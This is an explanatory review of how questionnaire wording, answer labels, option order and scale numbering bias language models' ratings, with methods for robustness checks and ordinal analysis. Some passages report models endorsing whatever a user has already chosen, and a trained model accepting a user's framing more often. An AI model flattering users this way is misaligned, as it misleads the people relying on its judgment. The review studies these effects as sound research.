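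The share can also greatly understate bias. If every model's answers were exactly 0.6 points too high, bias would not vary between models and its share would be 0%, even though every score on a one-directional questionnaire would be wrong.

However, a shared character probably does not fully explain the high shares. If the models were all firmly agreeable, with a trait score of 4.5, they would average about 4.5 on the forward items and 1.5 on the reverse ones. Meyer and colleagues found that models' estimated traits clustered near the midpoint on all five dimensions. Forward and reverse means were therefore close together, and the items' content had little effect on the average answer.

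Most of the 56 models are small by current standards, so the study's title fits small open models better than the leading proprietary ones. The researchers tested the proprietary models in April and May 2026, and interpreting a newer model's score requires that model's own forward and reverse means.

The study also covers only personality and risk. Average bias was larger on the risk instruments (0.51) than on the personality ones (0.30), so bias varies with the subject, and neither figure can be assumed to hold for morality. Some personality items, such as "I like to go to parties", make little sense for a model, and a moral statement may give it more to respond to.

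### Towards yes or towards no?

Earlier models seemed to lean towards agreement. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) took the mean score on forward items and subtracted the mean on reverse items after flipping their scores. This difference is twice the bias in the equation above. It was 0.6 for GPT-4 and 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, so their biases were about 0.3 and 0.75 points. The average for people was close to zero. Meyer and colleagues found biases in both directions among the 56 newer models.

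Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, reported that models tended to answer "no". Five models answered questions about legal texts, such as whether a contract clause was valid. The neutral version offered two options ("Valid" or "Void"). Other versions asked "Is this clause valid?", "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" or "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" In English, models answered "no" to the "agree" version 29% to 187% more often than they chose the second option in the neutral version. Braun concluded that models favour "no" in English whether "no" expresses agreement or disagreement, and found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

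Braun's own counts point to a different conclusion. In the "disagree" version, "no" means that the clause is valid, but Braun compares the number of "no" answers with the number of times the model chose "void" in the neutral version. It makes more sense to put the "agree" and "disagree" versions side by side. A consistent respondent says "yes" to exactly one question in each pair, so "yes" should make up 50% of the answers. Braun's counts for English give these percentages:

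| Model | "Yes" to "Do you agree?" | "Yes" to "Do you disagree?" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 59% | 63% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 42% | 78% | 60% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75% | 53% | 64% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38% | 92% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 57% | 49% |

Four of the five models lean towards "yes", and GPT-4o hardly leans at all. The same calculation gives averages of 53% to 81% in Polish and 43% to 67% in German, where some models lean towards "no".

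The yes/no questions may have drawn more "no" answers than the neutral version because answers to the neutral version were skewed towards the first option. Llama 3.1 8B picked the first option there 86% of the time, which suggests that it favoured whatever came first. Braun also found that switching to yes/no questions often made the answers more accurate, as one would expect if the first option had been picked too often in the neutral version.

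*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, a 2026 study of reasoning about probability, found that some models strongly favour "yes" and others strongly favour "no". If the direction of this bias differs between models, researchers cannot correct for it by subtracting the same amount from every model's scores.

### Where the bias might come from

One possible cause is training that rewards models for agreeing with users. Meyer and colleagues doubt this, because such training should push all models towards agreement, and they found biases in both directions. But companies train their models differently, so the argument is not decisive. They also did not test base models (models before this kind of training), so they could not tell whether the bias was already there.

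In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) asked 106 models about 20 personal decisions, such as whether to name a cat Luna or Willow, and tested both options each time so that a model's own preference would cancel out. Models endorsed an option 24 percentage points more often on average when the user had already settled on it than when the user asked whether it was the better choice. The increase appeared in 105 of the 106 models. Parikh also found some evidence that training affects this tendency by comparing versions of the open model OLMo 3.1 32B saved during training. A single training step raised the effect from 19 to 42 points.

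Training can therefore make a model more agreeable towards a user. But a questionnaire item may not count as the user's opinion. Even with users, the effect depends on the phrasing. Asking "Luna is the better choice, right?" lowered agreement by 7 points on average compared with the plain question. A more direct test would give forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items to a model at each stage of its training.

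Models might also misread negated items. A model that overlooked the "not" in "I do not worry" would agree with both "I worry" and "I do not worry", and would seem to have an agreement bias. Meyer and colleagues checked this by dropping all reverse-keyed personality items that contained a negation. The correlations between mean scores on forward- and reverse-keyed items changed by −.03 to +.08, so misread negations explain very little of the result.

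A model may also favour a particular label or position. In most questionnaires, "agree", the high numbers and one end of the list go together, so the bias Meyer and colleagues found could be a preference for any of these. The pattern remained when they reversed the options, but they did this for all items at once, so a model that favoured the last option would still have leaned the same way on every item.

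Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated these preferences using 20 moral dilemmas and ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models. The models answered "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?" about the same course of action, with "yes" and "no" in either order and also with neutral labels such as A and B. With reasoning switched off, about 95% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's usable answers across the two questions were "no" when "yes" was listed first, and about 75% were "no" when "no" was listed first. Most of this bias was a preference for the word "no", and the rest was a preference for the last option. With neutral labels, Sonnet 4.5 had no clear preference for rejecting the proposed action. Most of the bias disappeared when it reasoned before answering.

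GPT-5.6 Luna looked almost unbiased on the yes/no questions, but with neutral labels it seemed to favour the affirmative answer by 0.42, out of a maximum of 1. When Huang reworded the whole question instead of just replacing "approve" with "oppose", the preference shrank to between 0.07 and 0.13 and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

Labels and positions explain Sonnet 4.5's answers well, but the models differed too much for one explanation to cover them all. These were also yes/no answers, and nobody has yet divided the bias on agreement scales into label and position effects.

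### What this means for moral questionnaires

Researchers studying moral judgment can also confuse a bias with a value. In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether models prefer inaction, using 218 pairs of moral scenarios. In one pair, a friend can put down a badly injured deer. One version asks whether to have the friend do it, and the other says that the friend is about to do it and asks whether to intervene. Answering "no" to both spares the deer in the first version but lets the friend kill it in the second, so Lee and colleagues count it as a preference for inaction. The rate ranged from 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for Gemma 3 12B. But inaction is always "no" in these scenarios, so a model that just favoured the word "no" would give the same answers. Rewording half of the pairs so that "yes" meant inaction would distinguish a preference for inaction from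 a preference for the word "no".

The MFQ and MFQ-2 have no reverse-keyed items, so their scores combine trait and bias. On the MFQ-2's scale from 1 to 5, a care score of 4.2 could come from a trait of 3.6 and a bias of 0.6, or from a trait of 4.8 and a bias of −0.6. Repeating the questionnaire or adding more forward-keyed items would not separate the two. Adding up the six answers for each foundation, as *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) does, also adds up the bias. A bias of half a point per item adds three points to the total, and the standard deviation of the care totals in that study was only 4.2.

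A similar problem affects ratings of single words. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) had ten open models rate words on 14 dimensions and separated each model's average rating from its responses to particular words. On the morality dimension, models rated how far they related a word to "morality, rules or any other thing that governs my behavior", and their averages differed substantially. Kriegmair and Wulff call these differences bias, but agreement always meant a stronger link to morality, so a model with a high average may simply relate more words to morality.

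A high alpha on these questionnaires is not evidence that a model has moral values. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, did not calculate alpha for their 17 models because it is unclear what would count as a proper sample of models. They instead checked whether scores on different tests were related as psychologists would expect. Models with higher MFQ authority scores scored higher on benevolent sexism (.43), and those with higher fairness scores scored lower on hostile sexism (−.37). Acquiescence could produce the positive correlation if agreement raises both scores, but it would weaken the negative one. The negative correlation is therefore better evidence that the models responded to the items' content, though with 17 models a correlation of that size could easily be chance.

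Comparisons between foundations within one model are safer than comparisons between models, or between a model and people. If a model scores 4.2 on care and 3.1 on authority, and bias shifts both scores equally, the difference of 1.1 is still correct. But the bias may differ between foundations. Huang found that it was strongest in dilemmas where the model was nearly undecided and disappeared where the model had a firm view. A model with firm views on care and uncertain ones on purity could therefore have an almost correct care score and a badly distorted purity score. Bias also has little room to raise a score that is already near the top of the scale.

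The MFQ-2 allows a rough check for a tendency to agree. Its items, listed in *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, include a statement that equal incomes for all would improve the world and the statement "I think people who are more hardworking should end up with more money." The two items belong to different foundations and neither is reverse-keyed, but it is hard to hold both views strongly. A model that gives 5 to both is probably leaning towards agreement.

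A better solution is to add reverse-keyed items, but these are difficult to write for moral questions. A model may reject a statement such as "Other people's suffering is no concern of mine" because its training discourages callous statements. That would lower the mean answer to the reverse-keyed items, so the formula would overestimate the trait and underestimate any lean towards agreement. Less extreme statements, such as "People worry too much about hurting others' feelings", might avoid this.

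Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing the answer scale for half of the items, but they have not tested this. Reversing the scale would cancel a preference for high numbers or for the last option, but not a tendency to agree, because "strongly agree" means agreement wherever it appears on the scale.

Huang's study uses a method better suited to judgments of acts. Models rated the acceptability of a course of action and, in a separate conversation, of its alternative. The difference between the two ratings was the model's position, on a scale from −1 to 1. This position typically varied by only 0.10 to 0.21 across different wordings, number ranges and directions of the scale, while the biases in yes/no answers reached 0.9. Subtraction removes any bias that raises both ratings equally, so this stability does not show that either rating is accurate by itself. The sum of the two ratings does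 not measure that bias, because a model may reasonably consider both courses of action acceptable.

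## How much does a rating depend on the numbers, labels and order of the scale?

The difference between two ratings, which Huang used, stays fairly steady when the range of numbers changes, but a single rating may not. Survey researchers have known for decades that people, too, answer differently when only the numbers on a scale change.

In 1988, interviewers asked 1,032 West German adults how successful they had been in life and showed them a ladder with eleven rungs, running from "not at all successful" to "extremely successful". The rungs were numbered from 0 to 10 on some ladders and from −5 to +5 on others. Schwarz, Knauper and colleagues (1991), in *Rating Scales*, found that 34% of people chose one of the six lowest rungs on the 0 to 10 ladder, compared with 13% on the −5 to +5 ladder. The average rating was 6.4 on the first ladder and 7.3 on the second, after converting the second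 to a 0 to 10 scale.

Schwarz and colleagues argued that the numbers on a rating scale change the meaning of the words beside them. "Not at all successful" next to a 0 suggests an absence of success, while next to a −5 it suggests outright failure, which fewer people see in their own lives. People might also dislike giving themselves a negative number, so the researchers asked 22 students to interpret somebody else's rating. The students read that a person had rated their satisfaction with their health one point above the bottom of the scale, and guessed how often this person had seen a doctor in the past month. Their average guess was 2.2 visits when that point was numbered −4 and 1.0 when it was numbered 1.

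Schwarz and colleagues advised researchers to start a scale at 0 when the construct is unipolar, running from none of something to a lot of it, and to number the scale from negative to positive when the construct is bipolar, running between two opposites.

In *Color, Labels, and Interpretive Heuristics for Response Scales*, Tourangeau, Couper and Conrad (2007) found that answers on a seven-point scale moved towards the positive end when the numbers ran from −3 to +3 instead of 1 to 7. They also varied the scale's colours in two web surveys, and concluded that respondents pay attention even to incidental features like these.

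But negative numbers don't always push answers up. In *Between two minds*, Bottoni and Aizpurua (2025) asked 3,345 people in Hungary, Portugal and Great Britain to rate the effects of climate change from "extremely negative" to "extremely positive". For the effects on people around the world, 82% chose a point below the middle on a scale from −5 to +5, compared with 71% on a scale from 0 to 10. They suggest that the effect of negative numbers depends on the item, so no fixed correction would make the two scales comparable.

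### Sixteen scales for the same texts

Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, carried out the most systematic test of this on language models. The models rated the political leaning of 1,700 sentences from American news articles, the sentiment of 5,000 film reviews and the toxicity of 5,000 online comments. They did so on 16 scales, which combined three features:

- **Format:** either any number within the range (continuous) or whole numbers only (ordinal).
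- **Range:** 3, 5, 11 or 21 points.
- **Sign:** either centred on 0, such as −5 to +5, or without negative numbers, such as 0 to 10.

The study tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8 27B and GLM 5.3 Flash, each at its lowest level of reasoning. It used two prompts. The first contained only a request for a score. The second added a rubric that divided the construct into parts, such as insults, threats and profanity for toxicity, and instructions to score each part before giving a final score.

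Jo and colleagues then compared scales that differed in only one feature. There are 40 such pairs: 8 for format, 24 for range and 8 for sign. To compare scores from different scales, they first converted each one to a number between 0 and 1:

z = (score − lowest point) ÷ (highest point − lowest point)

A 3 on a scale from 1 to 5 and a 0 on a scale from −5 to +5 both become 0.5. The first measure is the average distance between a text's two converted scores:

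shift = average of |z on scale A − z on scale B|

The second measure divides the range into thirds, which for toxicity stand for "not toxic", "moderately toxic" and "extremely toxic", and counts how often a text lands in a different third:

category changes = number of texts in different thirds ÷ number of texts

The two can diverge. A move from 0.30 to 0.36 changes the category, while a move from 0.70 to 0.95 doesn't.

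Changing the format or the range shifted scores by 0.098 on average, and changing the sign shifted them by 0.085. Each kind of change put 18% to 20% of texts in a different category. Toxicity ratings were the most sensitive, with 29% to 40% of comments changing category depending on which feature changed, compared with 13% to 15% of texts for political leaning and 8% to 10% for sentiment.

The rubric made almost no difference. Detailed criteria should have helped if the models had been unsure what counts as toxic, so Jo and colleagues' result suggests that the models have difficulty turning a judgment into a number. Raising the reasoning level from lowest to highest reduced the shifts slightly in the three open models, by 0.006 to 0.016. For Qwen3.8 27B, however, more reasoning increased the share of category changes between ranges from 19.1% to 22.0%.

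### How much of this is rounding or chance?

Some of the shift is unavoidable, because a model that would give a text 0.3 on a continuous scale has to choose between 0, 0.5 and 1 on a 3-point scale. If continuous scores were spread evenly and the model always rounded to the nearest point, the average shift would be a quarter of the gap between points, or 0.125 on a 3-point scale and 0.0125 on a 21-point scale. Jo and colleagues observed shifts of 0.146 and 0.078 between continuous and ordinal scales.

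So rounding could explain most of the shift on the 3-point scale but very little on the 21-point one. The 21-point conclusion holds even if the scores aren't evenly spread, because rounding to the nearest of 21 points moves a score by at most 0.025, and the observed average shift was three times that.

The same is true of category changes. On a 3-point scale, every score between 0.25 and 0.33 rounds up from the lowest third to the middle one, and every score between 0.67 and 0.75 rounds down from the highest. If scores were evenly spread, this rounding alone would change the category of 16.7% of texts on a 3-point scale and only 1.7% on a 21-point scale. But the observed share was between 18% and 20% at every scale length.

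Chance is harder to rule out, because a model can give the same text different scores on the same scale, and Jo and colleagues didn't report how often this happened. They ran the three open models at a temperature of 1.0, which allows considerable random variation. Their very narrow confidence intervals reflect only which texts were in the sample. Random variation alone would also keep the average absolute difference above zero, because increases and decreases both count as positive.

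Changing the range of the continuous scales, where the format did not force rounding, shifted scores by 0.068, which is the cleanest estimate of the effect of range. In *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026), three models scored 996 short answers from 0 to 4, three times each. Scores from repeated runs differed by 0.10 to 0.24 points on average, or 0.025 to 0.06 of the scale. Grading answers is a different task, but if the variation between runs in Jo and colleagues' study was similar, it could account for a good part of the 0.068.

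Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, shows how to separate the two. GPT-4.1 judged which of two answers was better for each of 500 prompts, and Yorke ran every set of instructions at least twice. Repeating the standard instructions changed the outcome (win, tie or loss) for 21.2% of prompts, even at a temperature of zero. Yorke then subtracted this kind of variation from the effect of new instructions:

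excess = changes between A and B − (changes when repeating A + changes when repeating B) ÷ 2

Instructions that put accuracy first changed 26.9% of outcomes compared with the standard instructions. But repeating the same instructions also changed 21.2% of outcomes for one set and 19.3% for the other. The difference in instructions added only 6.7 percentage points to the average of those two rates, so three quarters of the apparent effect would have occurred anyway. Chance may account for a similar share of the 20% of category changes in Jo and colleagues' study, but only repeated runs could show whether it does.

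Yorke's study also shows why averages can look stable when individual ratings are not. Of the 105 prompts whose outcome changed between the first two standard runs, 56 moved towards one model and 49 towards the other. These changes largely cancelled out, so the overall score moved by about one point out of 100.

### When zero means "none"

Jo and colleagues found that 12% to 22% of the comments fell in the highest third for toxicity on continuous scales without negative numbers, compared with 47% to 52% on continuous scales centred on 0. This difference is far too large to be due to chance.

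Jo and colleagues' explanation is that the models treated 0 as "not toxic" wherever it stood on the scale, even though the prompt told them to give the lowest score when a text showed no toxicity. Suppose a model places a rude comment three steps above "not toxic". On a scale from 0 to 10 it answers 3, which converts to 0.30 and falls in the lowest third. If it also counts from 0 on a scale from −5 to +5, it again answers 3, but this converts to 0.80 and falls in the highest third.

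This resembles what Schwarz and colleagues found in people, who also seemed to read zero as the absence of something. It fits their advice too, since toxicity was the only unipolar construct of the three. But because the study included only one such construct, something else about toxicity could be responsible.

The study included no moral ratings, so applying its results to them is an inference. Wrongness, rated from "not at all wrong" to "extremely wrong", is unipolar like toxicity. On a scale from −2 to +2, a model might well give harmless acts a 0, the midpoint, and so appear to find them moderately wrong. Kirgis's scale from 0 to 4 avoids this problem. Dillion and colleagues used a scale from −4 (very immoral) to 4 (very moral). Negative numbers make sense there because the scale runs between opposites, and the film reviews are probably the better guide to how models would use it. But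 a rating of −2 on that scale can't simply be converted into a rating on Kirgis's.

### Moral ratings on different scales

In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six models score the same items from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The items came from six collections, including a set of moral scenarios called MoralChoice. Li and colleagues measured agreement between the scales with an intraclass correlation, which, unlike an ordinary correlation, falls if one scale produces higher scores throughout. Agreement was high for the moral scenarios but substantially lower for ratings of the quality of chatbot answers and summaries.

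None of these scales had negative numbers, the feature that caused the most trouble in Jo and colleagues' study. A high intraclass correlation is easier to reach when the acts being rated include both plainly acceptable and plainly terrible ones, and the same is true of the correlations in Schröder and colleagues' study.

The results for the Moral Foundations Questionnaire are less reassuring. *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* tested six open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on a six-point scale, once with 1 as the lowest answer and once with 1 as the highest. The researchers reversed the second set of scores so that both ran in the same direction. They calculated each score from the probabilities of the six digits, so random sampling can't explain any difference between the two sets.

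The questionnaire's two unscored items served as an attention check, which 92% of the human respondents passed. Three models failed it even with the usual numbering. Qwen3-8B had a 99% chance of passing with the usual numbering but a 30% chance with the numbering reversed, which suggests that its answers depended mostly on the digits and little on the words attached to them. Only Gemma 4 (the 4-billion-parameter version) and Qwen3-14B passed with both numberings.

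Even for these two, the distance from the average Norwegian depended on the numbering. The study measures it as

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

where x holds the model's five foundation scores, μ holds the human averages, and Σ describes how the scores vary and correlate among people. A gap counts for less where people themselves differ a lot. Reversing the numbers reduced d² from 5.42 to 2.80 for Gemma 4 and from 8.98 to 4.42 for Qwen3-14B. Because d² is a squared distance, the distances themselves fell by about 30%, not by half. That is still a large change for two versions of one questionnaire.

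The researchers reported the midpoint of the two runs because they couldn't tell which was more accurate. Averaging cancels a fixed bias toward high digits, but it doesn't make the score meaningful if a model's answers don't depend on the words. A model that always answered 5 would score 5 in one run and 2 in the other, and the average of 3.5 would look like a moderate moral outlook.

### Order, midpoints and wording

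Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, tested ten small changes to 62 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values. They reversed the answer options, removed "don't know", added or removed a middle option, and appended a plea not to refuse. They also introduced three kinds of typo, swapped in synonyms, paraphrased the question, and combined a paraphrase with reversed options. Nine models, including Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B, answered each version 25 times.

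All nine models favoured the last option. Llama 3.1 8B chose the same answer more than 20 times as often when it was at the end of the list instead of the beginning. In most of these reversals, however, the last option also seems to have had the highest number, so a preference for high numbers could have contributed.

People also show order effects on the telephone. In *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally*, Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues (2007) analysed 548 experiments in which interviewers read out two options, and found that order effects mostly favoured the second. With written questions, people tend to favour options near the top. Models don't consistently match the telephone pattern, since Llama 3.1 8B strongly favoured the first option in Braun's legal questions. The same model can evidently favour either end of the list, depending on the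 task and layout, so researchers need to measure its preference in their own questionnaire.

Adding a middle option moved the larger models' answers towards the centre, and it did so for all nine models when the scale went from four points to five. Some of this shift is legitimate, because a respondent with no view either way has no other suitable answer. But it means average distances from the centre aren't comparable between scales with and without a midpoint. Removing "don't know" hardly affected the larger models' answers, but some smaller models' answers moved slightly towards the centre.

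Rupprecht and colleagues measured the overall effect of each change by counting how often a model's 25 answers had exactly the same distribution as before. For the two largest models, the distributions matched on more than half of the questions in many cases. For the smallest, they matched on fewer than 5% on average. Paraphrasing reduced matches more than synonyms did, random wrong letters reduced them more than swapped letters, and the combined change reduced them most in eight of the nine models. Matches were also rarer on longer scales.

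This test is very strict. If a model gives one answer 80% of the time and another 20% of the time, two sets of 25 answers to the same question would contain the same number of each answer only about 14% of the time. Comparing types of change is informative, but the small models' low scores partly reflect how randomly they answer.

The order of the options also affects moral verdicts. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) reports that reversing the options flipped 14.3% of a model's verdicts on ambiguous MoralChoice scenarios. After the researchers trained the model on moral argumentation, using rewards it generated itself, the figure fell to 6.6%. But the trained model accepted a user's framing of a situation 7.5% of the time, up from 5.2% before training.

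The instructions before the question also affect the answers. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026), models could choose either side of a dilemma, a compromise, or a way of reframing the problem. The original prompt told them to consider feasibility and conflict resolution as well as ethics. With a neutral prompt, all 12 models chose the compromise or the reframing less often. Because every model shifted in the same direction, averaging their results would not cancel out the effect.

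### Two older studies that seem to disagree

In *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2024) wrote 2,578 pairs of survey questions and gave them to nine models, mostly versions of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. Some pairs differed in ways known to bias people's answers, such as the order of the options or the presence of a midpoint. Others differed only in typos, which people ignore. No model reproduced the human pattern for all five biases tested, and typos significantly changed every model's answers in at least some cases. The chat versions of Llama 2, which Meta had trained on human feedback, were less sensitive than the base versions to the changes that bias people, but more sensitive to typos.

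Huang, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They gave GPT-3.5 and three other models a 44-item personality questionnaire in 2,500 versions, combining five instructions, five wordings of the items, ten languages, five kinds of label (such as "1, 2" or "A, B") and two orders. They then compared GPT-3.5's average score under each of these options with its average under all the alternatives. Only 7 of the 135 comparisons differed by more than 0.15 points on the five-point scale. The standard deviations across versions were 0.3 to 0.4 points, compared with 0.7 to 0.9 among people.

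The two results are compatible. Each of Huang and colleagues' comparisons averages over hundreds of versions, so opposite shifts cancel out. The questionnaire also includes reverse-keyed items, which offset a tendency to choose one side of the scale. For a researcher who uses only one version, the standard deviation matters more. If it is 0.35 points, the difference between the scores from two randomly chosen versions has a standard deviation of about 0.5 points (0.35 × √2). That is small compared with the differences between people, but it could easily exceed the difference between two language models.

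Averages hide the rare questionnaire version that gives badly wrong results. About 3% of GPT-3.5's results were far from the rest, and nearly all of these came from Arabic or Chinese questionnaires that numbered the options and used 1 for "strongly agree". No single feature looked harmful by itself, so tests that changed one feature at a time might have missed the problem.

### What a robustness check should include

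A check of whether the scale affects ratings should start by repeating the original questionnaire unchanged, because otherwise nobody can separate the effect of a new scale from ordinary variation between runs. Yorke found that 2% to 21% of outcomes varied between repeats, depending on the instructions, so each alternative version needs its own repeat.

The researcher should choose the alternative scales before seeing any results. For ratings of wrongness, a reasonable set would be the original scale from 0 to 4, one from 1 to 5 and one from 0 to 10. A scale from −2 to +2 would change the meaning of the anchors, so a different result on it would be weak evidence that the original is unreliable. The researcher should include it only to compare studies that have used both kinds of scale.

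The effects of digits and position need separate tests. A researcher can test for a preference for the last option by reversing the list but keeping each description with its digit, so that "4 (extremely wrong)" comes first. They can test for a preference for high digits by keeping the descriptions in order but reversing the digits, so that 0 means "extremely wrong". They should also test at least one paraphrase of the instructions and items, after a person has confirmed that the meaning is unchanged. Ideally, they would also combine some of these changes, given GPT-3.5's results in Arabic and Chinese.

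Running the same prompt more times is a poor substitute for testing more versions of it. In simulated ratings from *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), repeated runs of one prompt on one model had a reliability of .93, which fell to .74 once differences between prompts and models counted as error. With a fixed budget, spreading the calls over several prompts and models improved the scores most.

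Researchers should report the average change in ratings between versions of the scale, with its sign, because a consistent shift in one direction does not cancel out in the average. They should also report the average size of the change per item, ignoring sign, and, alongside both figures, how much ratings vary when the same version is repeated. The researchers should say whether the study's conclusion holds in every version. If one model rates disloyalty 0.3 points higher than another on the original scale but 0.1 points lower on the alternative, the study has not shown which model treats disloyalty as more serious.

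Comparisons with people are harder to check this way. A researcher can collect a model's ratings on a new scale in an afternoon, but the human averages usually come from an old survey that used one set of numbers. Since the numbers affect people's ratings too, testing a human–model difference on another scale requires new ratings from people.

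## May the ratings be averaged like ordinary numbers?

Kirgis's foundation scores are averages of ratings, and so are most of the human figures that researchers compare models with. Averaging assumes equal gaps between the scale points, and psychologists and statisticians have disagreed since the 1940s about whether this assumption is acceptable.

In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science asked a committee whether human sensation could be measured. After seven years of debate, its 19 members still disagreed. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, replied that there are several kinds of measurement, which differ in how the numbers can be changed without losing information. On an interval scale such as Celsius, one can multiply every number by a positive constant and add another constant, as in a conversion to Fahrenheit. On an ordinal scale such as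 the hardness of minerals, one can substitute any numbers that keep the same order.

*Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) explains that Stevens concluded researchers should use only statistics that remain valid under every legitimate choice of numbers. On an ordinal scale, the median meets this requirement because the middle case stays in the middle, but the average does not. Stevens considered most psychological scales ordinal and said that averages strictly "ought not to be used with these scales", yet he saw "a kind of pragmatic sanction" for using them because the results were often fruitful. The size of the error from averaging depends on how unequal the gaps between scale points are.

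*Levels of measurement and statistical analyses* (2021) points out that statistical tests rarely assume anything about levels of measurement. A t-test, the standard test for a difference between two averages, makes assumptions about how the numbers are distributed. It can correctly show that one set of numbers has a higher average than another without showing that the respondents' latent positions differ in the same way.

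### When the spacing decides the result

Suppose two models rate four acts on a scale from 1 to 6. The first answers 4, 4, 4 and 4, and the second answers 3, 3, 3 and 6. The first has the higher average, 4 against 3.75. If the researcher had labelled the top point 8 instead of 6, the order of the scale points would be the same, but the second model would have the higher average, 4.25 against 4.

To see when this can happen, think of each boundary between neighbouring scale points as a cut. Then

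average = lowest label + sum over all cuts of (gap at the cut × share of ratings above the cut)

All of the first model's ratings lie above the cut between 3 and 4, compared with a quarter of the second model's. None of the first model's ratings lie above 4, compared with a quarter of the second's. The difference between the averages is therefore

0.75 × (gap from 3 to 4) − 0.25 × (gap from 4 to 6)

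The result reverses once the second gap is more than three times the first. With ordinary numbering it is twice as large.

The formula also shows when no relabelling can reverse a result. If one distribution has at least as large a share above every cut, every term in the difference is zero or positive, whatever the gaps are. Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items*, call this stochastic dominance and recommend checking for it before comparing averages. They give an invented example in which 100 Marines and 100 college students report how often they feel sad:

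| Share answering above | Marines | Students |
|---|---|---|
| "never" | 60% | 95% |
| "rarely" | 45% | 83% |
| "sometimes" | 40% | 64% |
| "often" | 30% | 20% |

On a scale from 1 to 5, the students average 3.62 and the Marines 2.75. But more Marines than students are always sad, so neither group is consistently sadder. Schnuerch and colleagues consider comparing the averages misleading, and a rank-based test would mislead in the same way, since it also reduces the two distributions to a single ordering.

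The risk of a reversal is less serious when it would require very unequal steps on the scale. For the Marines to come out sadder, the step from "often" to "always" would have to be more than 9.7 times as large as each of the other steps, which seems far-fetched. In the example of the two models, a factor of three was enough (or less, if the gap from 3 to 4 were also small). A researcher who finds a crossing can report how unequal the steps would have to be to change the result, and readers can judge whether the scale's wording makes this plausible.

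Crossings are almost inevitable when a model always gives the same answer. Suppose it always rates an act 3 on a scale from 0 to 4, while some people answer 4 and others 2 or less. The model then has a larger share of ratings at 3 or higher, but a smaller share at 4. Whether it judges the act more harshly than people do on average depends on the spacing between the scale's points. If it always answers 4, no relabelling that preserves the order of the answers can put its average below theirs.

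### Thresholds instead of equal gaps

A cumulative link model avoids the assumption of equal gaps by estimating where one answer gives way to the next. Syiem and Velloso (2026), in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*, derive it from a latent variable, in this case how wrong an act seems to the respondent at the moment of answering:

latent position = βx + random variation

Here x is 0 under the original prompt and 1 under a new one, so β is the effect of the new prompt. A scale with five points has four thresholds, τ₁ to τ₄. The respondent gives the lowest answer if the latent position is at or below τ₁, the second-lowest if it is between τ₁ and τ₂, and so on. Numbering the answers from 1, an answer is k or lower exactly when the random variation is no greater than τₖ − βx. This gives

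P(answer ≤ k) = F(τₖ − βx)

where F(z) is the probability that the random variation is z or less. Subtracting neighbouring values gives the probability of a single answer:

P(answer = k) = F(τₖ − βx) − F(τₖ₋₁ − βx)

The thresholds come from the data. If 10% of respondents give the lowest answer and the latent variable follows a standard normal distribution, the first threshold is at −1.28, because 10% of that distribution lies below −1.28. If another 15% give the second-lowest answer, the next threshold is at −0.67, because 25% of the distribution lies below that point. In practice, the software estimates the thresholds and β together.

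Many researchers use the logistic distribution instead, with F(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ), because the coefficient then has a simple interpretation. The odds of an answer above k are

P(answer > k) ÷ P(answer ≤ k) = e^(βx − τₖ)

so moving from the original prompt to the new one multiplies the odds by e^β at every cut. Syiem and Velloso report a coefficient of −1.1951 for one comparison, which gives an odds ratio of e^−1.1951 = 0.303.

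Suppose a new prompt had this effect on ratings of wrongness from 0 to 4. If half the ratings were above 2 under the original prompt, the odds of such a rating were 1. Under the new prompt they are 0.303, and the share falls to 0.303 ÷ 1.303, or 23%. Repeating this at each cut and subtracting gives the whole distribution:

| Rating | Original prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 15% |
| 1 | 15% | 30% |
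| 2 | 30% | 32% |
| 3 | 30% | 16% |
| 4 | 20% | 7% |

Odds ratios are easy to misread. Syiem and Velloso suggest reporting that a higher rating is 70% "less likely", but their odds ratio means that the odds fall by 70%. In the table, the chance of a 4 falls by 65%, while the chance of a rating of at least 1 falls by only 10%. A paper that reports an odds ratio should therefore also show the probability of each rating.

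The model assumes that β is the same at every cut and, in its basic form, that the random variation has the same spread in both conditions. Researchers can test and relax both assumptions, and Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) provide a tutorial on ordinal models with free software. The choice of latent distribution is harder to avoid. Schnuerch and colleagues note that whether an effect is constant across thresholds depends on that choice, whereas dominance does not.

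### False, missed and reversed differences

Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, searched three leading psychology journals for articles that mentioned "Likert". Every article that analysed ordinal data treated the ratings as ordinary numbers. *Ordinal Models*, a set of workshop notes, gives the number of articles as 68.

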